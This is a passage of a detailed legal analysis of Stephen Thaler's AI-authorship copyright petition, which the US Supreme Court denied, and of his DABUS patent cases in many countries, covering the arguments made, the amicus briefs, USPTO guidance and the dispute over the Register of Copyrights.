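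Howell had already identified the main difficulty, that property doctrines can't transfer a right that doesn't exist. A calf is property whoever owns it, so a court only has to decide between claimants. But copyright exists only where Congress has provided for it, and accession can't create one if the statute doesn't protect machine-made pictures. The same objection defeats the opening brief's related theory that Thaler was entitled to the copyright because he was the first to take possession of it. Abbott left that theory out of the Supreme Court petition.

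Accession would also have awkward results in other cases. In his discussion of the petition, Crouch observed that Thaler avoided some "thorny problems" because he both owned and used his system. Most people who generate images use a company's system. If copyright followed ownership of the machine, the company would initially own the rights in every customer's pictures, and customers would get those rights only if its terms of service transferred them.

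The government also told the justices that Thaler had failed to preserve the accession argument, but the rulings leave this unclear. Howell rejected the argument because there was no copyright to pass to Thaler. The D.C. Circuit described the argument he had waived as the claim that he was the author because he "made and used" the machine, but the pages of his brief it cited for this are mostly about property, according to the brief's table of contents. The panel may have meant the waiver to cover accession, or it may have seen no need to discuss a theory that could not succeed without a copyright.

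### What did Thaler contribute?

By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the two sides disagreed about what Thaler had conceded. The Department of Justice told the justices he had stated that the image involved no "creative contribution from a human actor". Abbott correctly replied that these were not his client's words. They come from the Review Board's summary of what Thaler had told it, which the D.C. Circuit quoted. Thaler had said only that the picture lacked "traditional" human authorship. In Abbott's view, this did not rule out "non-traditional and indirect creative contributions" that Thaler made by building and using the system.

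"Traditional" can be read that way, since a person who designs a machine and sets it running has contributed something, even without choosing a single color. But "autonomously" is the harder word for Thaler, and Abbott's reply did not address it. Abbott also claimed that Thaler had "consistently argued" for recognition as the author, including in his letters to the Office. Those letters were part of the record, as Abbott stressed, but in the first of them Abbott had asked the Office to treat the AI as the author and Thaler as the owner. Abbott had also written in the petition that the application itself identified Thaler as the machine's user and programmer. The application mentions neither role, and that description came later, in the letters.

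Abbott was in a difficult position because he also needed the concession. He had argued that the justices should take the case because its facts were undisputed, as Thaler had "specifically disclaimed a traditional authorial contribution". If Thaler had seriously claimed to have shaped the image, the parties would have had to argue about how much he had contributed.

Thaler added to the confusion after the denial. *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026), published by the law firm Mayer Brown on March 10, described him as a computer scientist who "provided prompts to his AI system" and did not edit the result. The firm spoke with Thaler and issued a new version the next day. *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) reported that he had neither prompted the system nor altered the image. A copy of the first version on JD Supra, a site that republishes law firms'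 articles, still has the old wording.

The correction fits what Thaler told the Office in 2018 much better than what his lawyers told Howell. The two accounts may be compatible if the "instructions" in his court filings meant how he had programmed and set up the machine, rather than a description of the picture he wanted. But Howell understood those filings to include a claim about prompting, and Abbott's petition said that Thaler "directed the AI to make the Work". Both versions of the note say that Thaler never claimed the image contained any human authorship, which is true of his application but not of his later arguments in court. No court heard evidence on any of this, and a remark to a law firm doesn't settle it.

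### If he had named himself

If Thaler had entered his own name as the author in 2018 and said nothing about AI, the Office would probably have registered the picture, as Abbott pointed out in 2019. Thaler would then have had no refusal to challenge, and the question of his authorship might have come up only if he had sued someone for copying the image and the defendant had looked into its origins.

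If Thaler had instead disclosed the machine's role and claimed to have directed it, the Office would have had to judge his contribution, and it would probably still have refused registration. In 2023 it denied protection to the images in a comic book whose author had reportedly written hundreds or thousands of prompts, and to a prize-winning picture whose maker had used at least 624. Abbott cited both refusals in his reply and described the human involvement in them as "far beyond the involvement in the present case".

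A refusal on that ground would have put before the courts the different question of how much a person must contribute. The D.C. Circuit did not hold that building or running a system is enough, though its remark that the author could be whoever "created, operated, or used" the system seems to favor Thaler, who says he did all three. The panel called disputes over where to draw the line "neither here nor there" in his case.

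If Thaler really gave the machine no prompts and left its output alone, he would have had to argue that making the machine made him the author of whatever it produced. Sarony won his case in 1884 by pointing to choices he had made about one photograph, and Thaler's record contains no such choices. He would probably have lost, but the judges would have had to say what his claim lacked, and that would have been more useful to people who make pictures with AI than a ruling about a machine named as sole author. Mayer Brown suggested that an answer might come instead from *Allen v. Perlmutter*, then pending in Colorado. In that case, the maker of the prize-winning picture is challenging the Office's refusal.

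## Why did Thaler name a machine, and how did his patent cases end?

The copyright application was one of a series of test cases in which Thaler and Abbott named a machine as author or inventor, a role the law normally reserves for people. Most of the others concern patents, and the lawyers behind them call their campaign the Artificial Inventor Project. The project's *Team* page lists attorneys in more than a dozen countries, led by Abbott and all working without pay.

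A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, usually for 20 years, in return for publishing how it works. Unlike copyright, a patent exists only if a government office grants it, and in most countries the application must name the inventor. In October and November 2018, Thaler applied in the United Kingdom for patents on two inventions and stated that he had invented neither. The British office can assess whether an invention is new before considering who made it. According to The Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, both inventions passed this preliminary check. Thaler named the inventor only after that, in July 2019, as DABUS, an AI system he had built. His lawyers could therefore present inventorship as the only obstacle to a patent.

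Abbott (2019) described the inventions in *The Artificial Inventor Project* as ones for which "no natural person, as traditionally defined, qualifies as an inventor". The Project argues that naming a person as inventor in such a case would be dishonest and, in the United States and Canada, possibly criminal. As in the copyright case, it also objects to people taking credit for a machine's work and wants the rights to go to Thaler, as the machine's owner, under the doctrine of accession.

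Abbott argues that legal protection encourages people to build creative machines. The Project adds that patents would also lead them to publish results they might otherwise keep secret and to bring products to market. Its example is a new medicine, where most of the cost comes from clinical testing, not the initial discovery. This argument supports patents better than it supports copyright in a picture, because publishing a picture requires no comparable investment.

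Some patent lawyers doubted from the start that naming a machine as inventor mattered. Techrights (2019), a blog critical of the patent industry, quoted Rose Hughes of the legal blog IPKat, who found it "slightly irrelevant" because what counts in law is who owns an invention. But ownership normally starts with the inventor, so if an invention has no inventor, the applicant has nobody to acquire the right to a patent from. Thaler lost several of his cases partly for this reason.

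### The Creativity Machine and DABUS

Both systems consist of neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. The Creativity Machine is the older design. One of the patents he cites for it, US 5,659,666, describes a process with these steps:

1. Someone trains a network on examples from a particular field.
2. The system disturbs the trained network, so that it produces variations on what it has learned.
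3. A second network evaluates the variations and selects some of them.
4. The second network's output can feed back into the first and influence what it produces next.

DABUS uses many networks in place of the single generating one. These networks generate ideas by altering the connections between them, according to *World first patent applications filed for inventions generated solely by artificial intelligence*, a press release from the University of Surrey, where Abbott teaches. A second system of networks detects important consequences of the ideas and strengthens the ideas it predicts to be novel and salient. Thaler called the process "unsupervised generative learning" in evidence for his New Zealand application, according to a summary by the law firm Bell Gully. "Unsupervised" usually means that nobody labels the training examples with the right answers.

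DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", and in 2021 Thaler published an article about his work, titled "Vast Topological Learning and Sentient AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). But the process described above does not require a system to feel anything, and the patent cases did not depend on whether DABUS does. Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal, No. 21-2347 (Fed. Cir. 2022)* (2022) quotes a plainer description from the US proceedings: "a collection of source code or programming and a software program".

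Thaler's key claim was that DABUS invented autonomously. He told the patent offices that it had received only general training, without special data or a particular problem to solve, and had itself identified what was new in its output. No court has tested this. The High Court of Justice's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) quotes Lord Kitchin of the UK Supreme Court as writing that the question whether DABUS really created the inventions "has therefore never been investigated". The British office had no power to investigate Thaler's account, so the judges assumed it was true. In 2021 a committee of epi, the professional body of European patent attorneys, complained that nobody had explained how the machine devised the inventions and called its supposed contribution "spurious".

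A process of generating and selecting ideas can run with hardly any human guidance or with a lot, depending largely on who chose the training data, who decided what counts as a good result and who sorted through the rejects. The British check of the inventions could not establish who did these things, since an invention can be new whether a machine or a person thought of it. "Spurious" may be too harsh, but Thaler's claim that the machine was fully autonomous rests only on his own account.

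Sources often treat DABUS and the Creativity Machine as one system, partly because of how Thaler's filings describe them. His British forms claimed the patents "by ownership of the creativity machine DABUS", while his European ones referred to "DABUS and a Creativity Machine". Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that Thaler filed a copyright application in India with DABUS as the author. "Creativity machine" may therefore be a general term for systems like DABUS. However, the US copyright application for "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" names only the "Creativity Machine", so it does not support accounts that say DABUS made the work.

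### The inventions and the rulings

The first invention is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal profile, meaning a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Each pit on one side of the wall forms a bulge on the other, so containers can lock together. The shape is also supposed to improve grip and heat transfer. The second invention is an emergency beacon that flashes about four times a second in an irregular, fractal rhythm. According to the application, this "neural flame" stands out from other lights because it triggers the filters that people or machines use to detect anomalies.

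Thaler combined the two in an international application in September 2019 and pursued it in 18 jurisdictions. The main results are as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | The office granted a patent in July 2021 with DABUS as inventor | It checks formalities but does not examine whether an invention is new |
| Australia | A judge ruled for Thaler in July 2021, but the full Federal Court reversed this in April 2022 and the High Court declined the case that November | An inventor must be a natural person |
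| United States | The Federal Circuit ruled against Thaler in August 2022, and the Supreme Court declined the case in April 2023 | The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual" |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court ruled against Thaler in December 2023, and the High Court did so again in September 2025 | DABUS is not a person, and Thaler's later claim to be the inventor contradicted his own account |
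| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice let the application go forward in June 2024 with Thaler as inventor | An inventor must be human, but AI may make the main contribution |
| Switzerland | The Federal Administrative Court accepted Thaler as inventor in June 2025 | He trained DABUS and recognized its output as an invention |
| European Patent Office (EPO) | Its appeal boards ruled against Thaler in December 2021 and February 2026 | An inventor needs legal capacity, and his later forms were contradictory |
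| Japan | The Intellectual Property High Court ruled against Thaler in January 2025, and the Supreme Court dismissed his appeal in March 2026 | Patent law covers only inventions by natural persons |

Only South Africa has granted a full patent that names DABUS as inventor. Bosse (2025), in *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, fairly considers the grant's significance overblown. The patent office did check formalities, including the naming of an inventor, but no court there has reviewed its decision.

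Thaler's only court victory for the idea that a machine can be an inventor came in Australia and stood for less than nine months. Justice Jonathan Beach held that Australian law allowed machine inventors and that the machine's owner had the clearest claim to the patent.

Thaler's patent case in Japan ended on March 4, 2026, two days after the US Supreme Court declined to hear his copyright case. SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law center, reports that the dispute was over Thaler's refusal to put a human name on a form. Yabe (2025), in *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, also calls it a dispute about formality, but notes that the judges went on to consider who should qualify as an inventor under current law. SOFTIC expects the legislature to consider patents for AI-generated inventions, as the lower court had suggested.

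According to the Project, as of March 2026 Israel, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia had also issued final refusals of the application, and appeals were pending in Brazil, Canada, China, New Zealand and South Korea. India and Singapore had not yet examined it.

In Canada, the Commissioner of Patents refused the application in June 2025. The board that advised her held that "inventor" ordinarily means a person and remarked that AI systems "do not need incentives" (quoted in Mondaq). Howell had made the same point about machines and copyright. Thaler appealed in December 2025, and Elmallah, Reingold and Burns (2025) expected in *Appeal Filed* that a single judge would hear the appeal in the second half of 2026.

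The New Zealand High Court ruled against Thaler in March 2023, holding that expanding the definition of an inventor was a matter for Parliament. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on February 24, 2026. Before the hearing, his lawyer Clive Elliott told RNZ in *Can artificial intelligence legally be an inventor?* that Parliament knew about AI when it passed the country's Patents Act in 2013 and did not exclude it. Abbott similarly argued that the US Copyright Act does not exclude non-humans.

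### When Thaler named himself

British law requires an applicant to identify the person "whom he believes to be the inventor". On December 20, 2023, the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that DABUS could not be that person, and that owning the machine gave Thaler no right to its inventions. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the justices said they were not deciding whether anyone could patent an autonomous machine's advances. Lord Kitchin added that if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool", the outcome "might well have been different".

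Two days later Thaler filed a form naming himself as the inventor. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". He explained that his view of the facts had not changed, but his understanding of the law had. Michael Tappin, who heard the appeal in the High Court, pointed out that the Supreme Court had not changed the test for when a *person* is an inventor. In September 2025 he held that the form was "obviously defective" because it identified DABUS as the true deviser. The Court of Appeal refused to take the case.

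Thaler also tried naming himself as inventor at the EPO, where he had more encouragement. In its 2021 decision against him, the appeal board had said it knew of no case law that would prevent a device's user or owner from naming himself as inventor. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0528/25* (2026) records that he then named himself in a new application but again attached an account of how DABUS had conceived the invention. The board held that it could not tell from these papers whom he meant to name. It also rejected a version saying he had "caused" DABUS to conceive the invention, because the inventor is whoever conceives it.

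His last version contained only his name. The board acknowledged that this might solve the problem, but refused to consider it because he had filed it only in January 2026, weeks before the hearing. The examiners had twice invited him to submit a new version in 2024, and he had declined. Just Patent Law (2026) notes that he has filed another application split off from this one, so the European dispute may continue.

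Thaler succeeded in Germany on very similar facts. The court there accepted a form that named him as the inventor who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention, but rejected one that named him and stated that DABUS had created it. Both forms described the same machine and the same invention. The EPO board distinguished the German case partly because the EPO's form is for applicants who are not the sole inventor.

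Abbott's old complaint that the law rewards silence has some merit here. The British government's lawyer told the UK Supreme Court that if Thaler had named himself at the outset, the patent office would have accepted it without question. But the British and European judges rejected his papers because he claimed to be the inventor and then explained why he wasn't, not because he mentioned AI. Howell had similarly refused to let him contradict his copyright application.

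### "Individual" and "author" in US law

Thaler lost both his American cases, but the patent case was easier for the government because the Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. The main question in *Thaler v. Vidal* was therefore what "individual" means. The case was decided by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases. According to Fed Circuit Blog, Judge Leonard Stark's opinion relied on Supreme Court cases, dictionaries and a statute on how to read federal laws. He concluded that Congress uses the word for natural persons unless it indicates otherwise, and he found no such indication in the Patent Act. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on April 24, 2023, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*.

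The Copyright Act contains no such definition of "author" for Millett to interpret. Thaler could also point out that companies can be authors under copyright law, whereas under US patent law a company cannot be an inventor and has to acquire the patent from the employees who made the invention. The copyright case was therefore more open, and a judge could have ruled for Thaler without disagreeing with *Thaler v. Vidal*.

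The two laws also differ in what a person must contribute. US patent law requires an inventor to conceive the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of it in complete, working form. Someone who has that idea can leave a machine to carry it out and still be the inventor. Copyright protects only the way an idea is expressed, so a person who supplies the idea and lets a machine do the rest has a weaker claim to be the author.

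The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued its current guidance, *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025), in November 2025. Under this guidance, the legal standard is the same whether or not anyone used AI, and only natural persons can be inventors. AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment. The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that used the *Pannu* factors, a test for whether a collaborator contributed enough to be a joint inventor. Under that version, a person who used AI could qualify as an inventor by making a significant contribution to the invention. Digital Policy Alert explains that the Office now applies the factors only among human collaborators, since an AI system cannot be a joint inventor.

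Read literally, the new test could be harder for someone who works alone with AI, because that person must have conceived the whole invention, not just contributed to it. Rich and Borella (2025) expect the opposite in practice. They argue that the administration has changed but the case law has not, and that the Office is now encouraging examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

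Lenient examination may not help a patent owner in court. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on an alert from the law firm Nixon Peabody, notes that the US patent office's guidance does not bind judges, who had yet to address it by November 2026. The firm expects defendants in patent suits to argue that an invention had no human inventor, and warns that a single claim without one could invalidate a whole patent, including the claims to which people did contribute. It therefore advises inventors to keep their prompts. Giving an AI system genetic data from particular cancer patients and asking for genes that meet set conditions would be good evidence of a human idea. Asking it to find possible treatments in all available cancer data would not, unless a person then did creative work in selecting or testing the results.

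The guidance also limits how Thaler could use a foreign application. Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that a US application may not name an AI tool as inventor, even if it claims priority (the benefit of an earlier filing date) from a foreign application that does.

### Did the test cases clarify the law?

Thaler's patent cases did settle whether an applicant can name a machine as inventor. There was little authority on this before 2019, and the top courts of the UK, Japan, the United States and Australia have since left Thaler with no further appeal. A company that uses AI in research now knows that it must name a human inventor to get a patent in any of those countries. Malte Köllner, who represents Thaler in Germany, argued in World IP Review that the German ruling offers a path to a common European approach. He has an obvious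 interest in that view, but the Swiss decision a year later supports it. The EPO board also agreed in principle that a person can be the inventor of something developed with AI.

Most inventors who use AI, however, do not want to name the machine as the inventor. They need to know how much they must contribute themselves. Judges had little reason to decide that in Thaler's cases, because he insisted that he had contributed nothing inventive. The Federal Circuit did not rule on inventions that people make with AI's help. Tappin wrote that his case was "not the occasion" to discuss what contribution is enough, and the EPO board also declined to decide it. The Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2025) observed that even if Thaler won in Canada, it would still be unclear how much human input is needed and whether supervising the machine is enough.

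The critics are right about the cases in which Thaler argued that DABUS was the inventor. The German and Swiss rulings are more useful because the courts there also had to consider him as the inventor. To be an inventor in Germany, a person must have significantly influenced the overall result, but the type and intensity of the contribution are not decisive. The Swiss court was satisfied that Thaler had helped to provide data and training and had recognized that the results were an invention. That is hard to reconcile with his statements in Britain and at the EPO that the machine, not a person, had recognized what was new. The Swiss test is also much easier to meet than the US requirement of conception, so Thaler can be the inventor of the food container in Switzerland but would probably not qualify in the United States.

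## What was the Supreme Court asked, and what reasons were there to decline?

Thaler needed the votes of four of the nine justices to get a hearing. The justices vote on petitions in private conferences and rarely explain a refusal. They gave no reasons for this one, so any account of why they declined is an inference from what the two sides filed and when. SCOTUSblog's copy of the docket shows the main steps:

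| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | The Chief Justice extends Thaler's deadline from August 10 to October 9 |
| October 9, 2025 | Thaler files the petition |
| October 28, 2025 | The government waives its right to respond |
| November 25, 2025 | The Court schedules the petition for its December 12 conference |
| November 26, 2025 | The Court asks the government to respond after all |
| January 23, 2026 | The government files its opposition, after a one-month extension |
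| February 9, 2026 | Thaler replies |
| February 27, 2026 | The petition comes up at the justices' conference |
| March 2, 2026 | The Court denies it |

The government often waives its response when it thinks a petition has little chance. But the Court doesn't normally grant a petition without hearing from the other side, and a single justice can ask for a response. The November 26 request suggests that at least one justice thought the petition deserved a closer look. It delayed the vote by eleven weeks, but it isn't evidence that the three other justices needed to grant the petition were interested.

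### Two versions of the question

A petition has to state the question that the Court would decide, and the other side may restate it. The two versions in this case were quite different:

- Thaler asked whether copyright can protect works that an AI system produces "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person".
- The government asked whether the D.C. Circuit had correctly upheld the refusal to register "an image for which no human author had been identified".

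Thaler's version of the question covers every kind of work and every AI system. The words "direct" and "traditional" widen it further, because they also cover works to which a person contributed in some other way. Someone who types a prompt into an image generator and keeps the result might fit that description, since the Copyright Office says prompts alone don't make the user an author. A ruling for Thaler on this wording could have protected a vast number of pictures.

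Abbott said the wording came from the Copyright Office's own test, in which the Office considers whether a machine produced a work's "traditional elements of authorship". He had complained in the petition that the Office never defined those elements. If he was right, the justices would have had to define them before answering his question.

The government's version of the question concerns one image and one refusal to register it. The word "identified" shifts the focus from how the image was made to what Thaler wrote on the application. The Court could have answered yes because the application named a machine as the author, without deciding anything about people who create with AI. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called this a "strategic reframing" that left open the difficult questions about collaboration between people and AI.

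Like the D.C. Circuit, the government's wording leaves out Thaler's own claim to authorship. But it makes the ruling look narrower than it was, because Judge Millett's reading of the Copyright Act applies to every work, not just Thaler's application.

### What the outside briefs wanted

People who are not parties to a case can submit amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs. The docket lists three. All three urged the Court to take the case, but only one clearly argued that Thaler should win.

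In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Yanisky-Ravid, Lessig and colleagues, fourteen professors, researchers and lawyers joined by a law school clinic, argued for copyright in AI-generated works. They mainly proposed treating an AI system like an employee or contractor, with its user or owner holding the rights in the output and bearing responsibility for any infringement. They also argued that Thaler was a true author because he had programmed and trained the machine and chosen the result, or alternatively that an AI system could be an author when it did most of the creative work.

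Lawyers may offer inconsistent theories, but the theory about Thaler depended on facts that he had never given the Copyright Office. The group also wrongly stated that the D.C. Circuit had deferred to the Office's interpretation of the law.

Two conservative groups, Phyllis Schlafly Eagles and the Eagle Forum Education & Legal Defense Fund, wanted the Court to decide whether the Constitution allows an AI program to be an author. *Brief of Amici Curiae Phyllis Schlafly Eagles* complained that the D.C. Circuit had "punted" by ruling only on the statute, which Congress can change, so human authors had no assurance that the rule would last. The brief formally supported Thaler and asked for review, but it acknowledged that the D.C. Circuit's result might be correct.

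This request was awkward because the Supreme Court seldom rules on a question that the lower courts have not decided, and Thaler's own question did not mention the Constitution. To get around this, Schlafly suggested sending the case back so that the lower courts could consider the constitutional question first.

Lea Bishop, a law professor who teaches copyright, supported neither side. In her view, machine authorship "has an easy answer", because only legal persons can own property. Bishop (2026), in *Brief of Professor Lea Bishop as Amicus Curiae*, wanted the Court to take up two other questions:

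- whether the Copyright Act protects people who create with generative software
- whether the Copyright Office may impose special registration burdens on them

She thought even a simple prompt could supply the small amount of creativity the law requires. She also wanted the Office to return to its old "rule of doubt", under which it registered a work if a court might reasonably find it protectable, even when the Office disagreed. The Office's 1950 manual stated the rule, but by 2014 its Compendium said that uncertainty about how a court might rule was not enough to justify registration.

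Bishop's brief may have had no influence. The Court did not accept the version she submitted in January, and the docket records another submission on March 8, six days after the denial.

### Was it a good case to take?

Lawyers call a case a good "vehicle" if it would let the Court answer an important question without having to settle disputes over facts or procedure. Abbott called Thaler's case an "ideal vehicle" because the justices would not need to work out how much Thaler and the machine had each contributed.

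Abbott also argued that the Court had to act quickly. Generative AI was already part of Photoshop, Canva and many other programs, and he expected that most commercial works submitted for registration would soon rely on it at least in part. If the Court declined to hear this case and overturned the Office's test in a later one, he wrote, "it will be too late", because the Office would already have held back AI during critical years.

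His own account partly undercuts this. He wrote that making works with AI had become mainstream since Thaler applied, so this happened while the Office was refusing to protect them. Doubts about ownership may still have put off some investors, but the petition gave no example of a project abandoned for this reason.

Bishop had better evidence of urgency. Thaler waited 39 months for the Copyright Office's final decision, and Bishop noted that the Office's examiners and Review Board have no deadline. Thaler's case then spent almost four more years in the courts, so if the justices wanted a different case about AI and authorship, they might have to wait a long time for one.

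The government's most conventional argument was that the courts of appeals did not disagree. The Supreme Court often takes a case because two of them have read the same federal law differently, so that people's rights depend on where they sue. The Department of Justice pointed out that Thaler could not name one appeals court that had ruled his way.

Abbott replied that there could not yet be a conflict, because his client was the first to challenge such a refusal in court. He pointed instead to a conflict with the United Kingdom and China, where he said AI-generated works could already have copyright. Different laws abroad may be a reason for Congress to reconsider American law, but they don't mean that American courts disagree. Schlafly predicted that other appeals courts would inevitably contradict the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, but the Court could wait to see whether they did.

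The two sides also disagreed about how much the case mattered. The Department of Justice said Abbott "vastly overstates" its significance, because the Office had registered hundreds of works that incorporate AI-generated material. Abbott answered that applicants must disclaim whatever the AI generated, which leaves a wholly AI-generated work with no protection. Both descriptions of the Office's practice are accurate. But to show that the practice did harm, Abbott relied on the refusals over the comic book and the prize-winning picture. Those refusals are a better argument for hearing a case like *Allen v. Perlmutter*, the Colorado suit over the picture.

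Bishop thought Thaler's case was cleaner than the Colorado one, which involved more than 600 prompts. She argued that so many prompts would make it harder for a court to separate creativity from mere effort, which does not earn copyright. Her concern is fair, but a court in the Colorado case can at least examine the prompts. Thaler's application and letters describe none, so the justices could not have judged whether he contributed even a little creativity.

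The petition's main weakness was that the case probably could not be both simple to decide and important. If the question was only whether a machine can be an author, the facts were simple, but the answer would affect few people, because hardly anyone else lists a machine as the sole author. Abbott wanted the case to help everyone who creates with AI. For that, the justices would first have had to get past Thaler's waiver of the claim that he was the author, and then judge his contribution from a record that barely mentioned it.

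### A prediction that the Court would take the case

On February 13, 2026, Edward Lee, a law professor who writes about AI and copyright, put the odds of the Court granting the petition at "better than even" in *There's a good chance the Supreme Court grants cert* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World). He disclosed that he had long argued against the Office's approach and that Abbott had cited two of his articles in the petition. He also admitted that predicting what the Court will do is "a bit of a fool's errand".

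Lee's best evidence was the Court's request for a response. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, the patent case, the government had also stayed silent, but the Court denied the petition without requesting one. Lee took the difference as a sign of interest. He also thought that the Court had room for the case, since it had accepted only two for the term beginning in October 2026, and that the Copyright Office's test raised serious legal doubts. On the day of the conference, he added in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *U.S. Supreme Court could take up its first AI case* (2026) that the patent statute is much clearer than the Copyright Act about who must be human, which gave the justices more to decide this time.

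Some of Lee's other reasons were weaker. He noted that the Court had taken *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, apparently the last copyright case in which Eagle Forum had asked for review. That is a single case, and he acknowledged that the Court had turned down petitions the group supported in other areas of law.

The docket suggests that any interest the justices had in the case ended after the government's response. The Court usually considers a petition at more than one conference before granting it, but it considered this one at a single conference and denied it on the next working day. Most likely, the justices saw no conflict to resolve and found Thaler's application too unusual to be worth their time. They may also have thought the D.C. Circuit was right, or preferred to wait for a case in which a person claims to be the author. The docket contains no evidence that favors one of these explanations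 over the others.

### The dispute over who leads the Copyright Office

While the Department of Justice was defending the Copyright Office against Thaler, it was also trying to remove the office's head, Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter. The Librarian of Congress appoints the Register, and the president nominates the Librarian, subject to the Senate's approval. According to SCOTUSblog, Carla Hayden, then the Librarian, appointed Perlmutter in October 2020. President Trump fired Hayden on May 8, 2025, and later named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. The attempt to remove Perlmutter came on May 10, one day after the Office released an early version of a report on AI, according to SCOTUSblog.

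Perlmutter sued to keep her job. A district judge refused to reinstate her while the case continued, but on September 10, 2025, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit granted her an injunction in *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025). The following month, the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. It argued in *Blanche v. Perlmutter* (2025) that the president may direct the Register's removal because the Library of Congress is part of the executive branch, as the D.C. Circuit had said in earlier cases.

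On October 30, three weeks after filing Thaler's petition, his lawyer asked the Supreme Court to hold it until the dispute over Perlmutter's dismissal was resolved. Abbott (2025), in *Request to Hold Petition for Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, also asked the Court to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission. His main reasons were that the outcome might change who the proper respondent was and that the Copyright Office's policies on AI might soon change. He added that Perlmutter's dismissal appeared to be related to her position on copyright in works created by AI.

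None of this was a strong reason to wait. Thaler had sued Perlmutter in her official capacity, along with the Office itself, so a new Register would have taken her place in the case. The report released just before her dismissal was about using copyrighted works to train AI, a different issue from whether AI's output can have copyright. A new Register might have been more generous to people who use AI as a tool, but could not have registered Thaler's picture without contradicting the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Act. The request was also hard to reconcile with the petition, in which Abbott had insisted that the Court resolve the question "today, not years from now".

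The Department of Justice opposed a hold because the outcome of the dispute over Perlmutter could not affect whether the Review Board's decision was correct. The Board had made its final decision in February 2022, years before that dispute began. The docket shows no separate ruling on Abbott's request, but the justices denied the petition while both of the other cases were still pending.

Crouch saw a possible sign of the dispute in the government's brief. He wrote that lawyers from both the Department of Justice and the Copyright Office would normally sign such a brief, but only the department's lawyers signed this one. That suggested to him "some disagreement in approach". He also noticed that the brief quoted the D.C. Circuit's broad remark about who can be the author of a work made with AI, which might cover more people than the Office accepts. But the brief also set out the Office's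 view that prompts alone are not enough and did not question it. The missing signatures may reflect the fight over Perlmutter's job more than any disagreement about copyright.

On November 26, 2025, the same day it asked the government to respond to Thaler, the Supreme Court postponed its decision on the government's request in Perlmutter's case. It wanted to decide *Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*, which concerned a governor of the Federal Reserve, first. Only Justice Clarence Thomas noted that he would have granted the request at once. The Court ruled in both cases at the end of June 2026. On June 30 it let Perlmutter remain in office, as Roll Call reported in *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The order was temporary, as Mount (2026) stressed in *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now*, and the Court had still not decided whether her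 removal was lawful.

In *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter* (2026), the law professor Blake Reid considered the two rulings bad for Perlmutter on the whole, because *Slaughter* treats making rules and deciding disputes within an agency as executive work, and the Copyright Office does some of both. He thought her best argument was a narrower one about the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which lets a president fill certain posts temporarily without Senate confirmation. If that law does not cover the Library of Congress, Blanche was never validly acting Librarian and had no power to replace her.

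In early July, the district judge asked both sides for further arguments. By early October, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*, the administration was asking the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Perlmutter during the appeal. It argued that the ruling protecting the Federal Reserve governor did not entitle Perlmutter to stay. Reid pointed out that even if she wins, the president can nominate a new Librarian, who could lawfully replace her once confirmed by the Senate.

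## What does the denial mean in law, and how did the press report it?

The Supreme Court's denial ended Thaler's case without deciding whether a machine can be an author. The Copyright Office can still rely on the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Thaler, but it has no Supreme Court ruling on the question. Some news reports explained this correctly, but others wrongly described the denial as a judgment by the justices.

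### What a denial decides

Justice Felix Frankfurter gave the standard explanation of a denial in *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950). A Baltimore court had fined broadcasters for contempt over broadcasts about a man in custody on a murder charge. Maryland's Court of Appeals reversed the convictions, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision. Frankfurter wrote that a denial means only that "fewer than four members of the Court" thought the case worth reviewing, and that it carries "no implication whatever regarding the Court's views on the merits".

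Frankfurter was writing for himself, not for the Court, but he said the Court had stated this position "again and again". He repeated the point in another memorandum, quoting the Court's usual formula that a denial "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits".

The justices who vote against hearing a case needn't agree on why. According to Frankfurter, they may think the petition came too late, the record is "cloudy" or the lower courts should work on the question first. Explaining every refusal would also take too much time. In the three terms before he wrote, the Court denied about five petitions for every case it decided.

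Frankfurter also warned against reading anything into a lack of dissents. Vadum (2026), in *Supreme Court Declines Case About Copyrights for Material Created by AI*, correctly reported that the order was unsigned and unexplained, but added that "No justices dissented." People outside the Court know only that no justice recorded a dissent. As many as three could have voted to hear Thaler's case without saying so.

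A denial therefore sets no precedent. Lower courts can't treat it as a ruling in the Copyright Office's favor, and the justices can still take another case on the same question and decide it either way. In October 2014, for example, the Court turned away several petitions about same-sex marriage, then decided the issue the following June.

### Whom the D.C. Circuit's ruling binds

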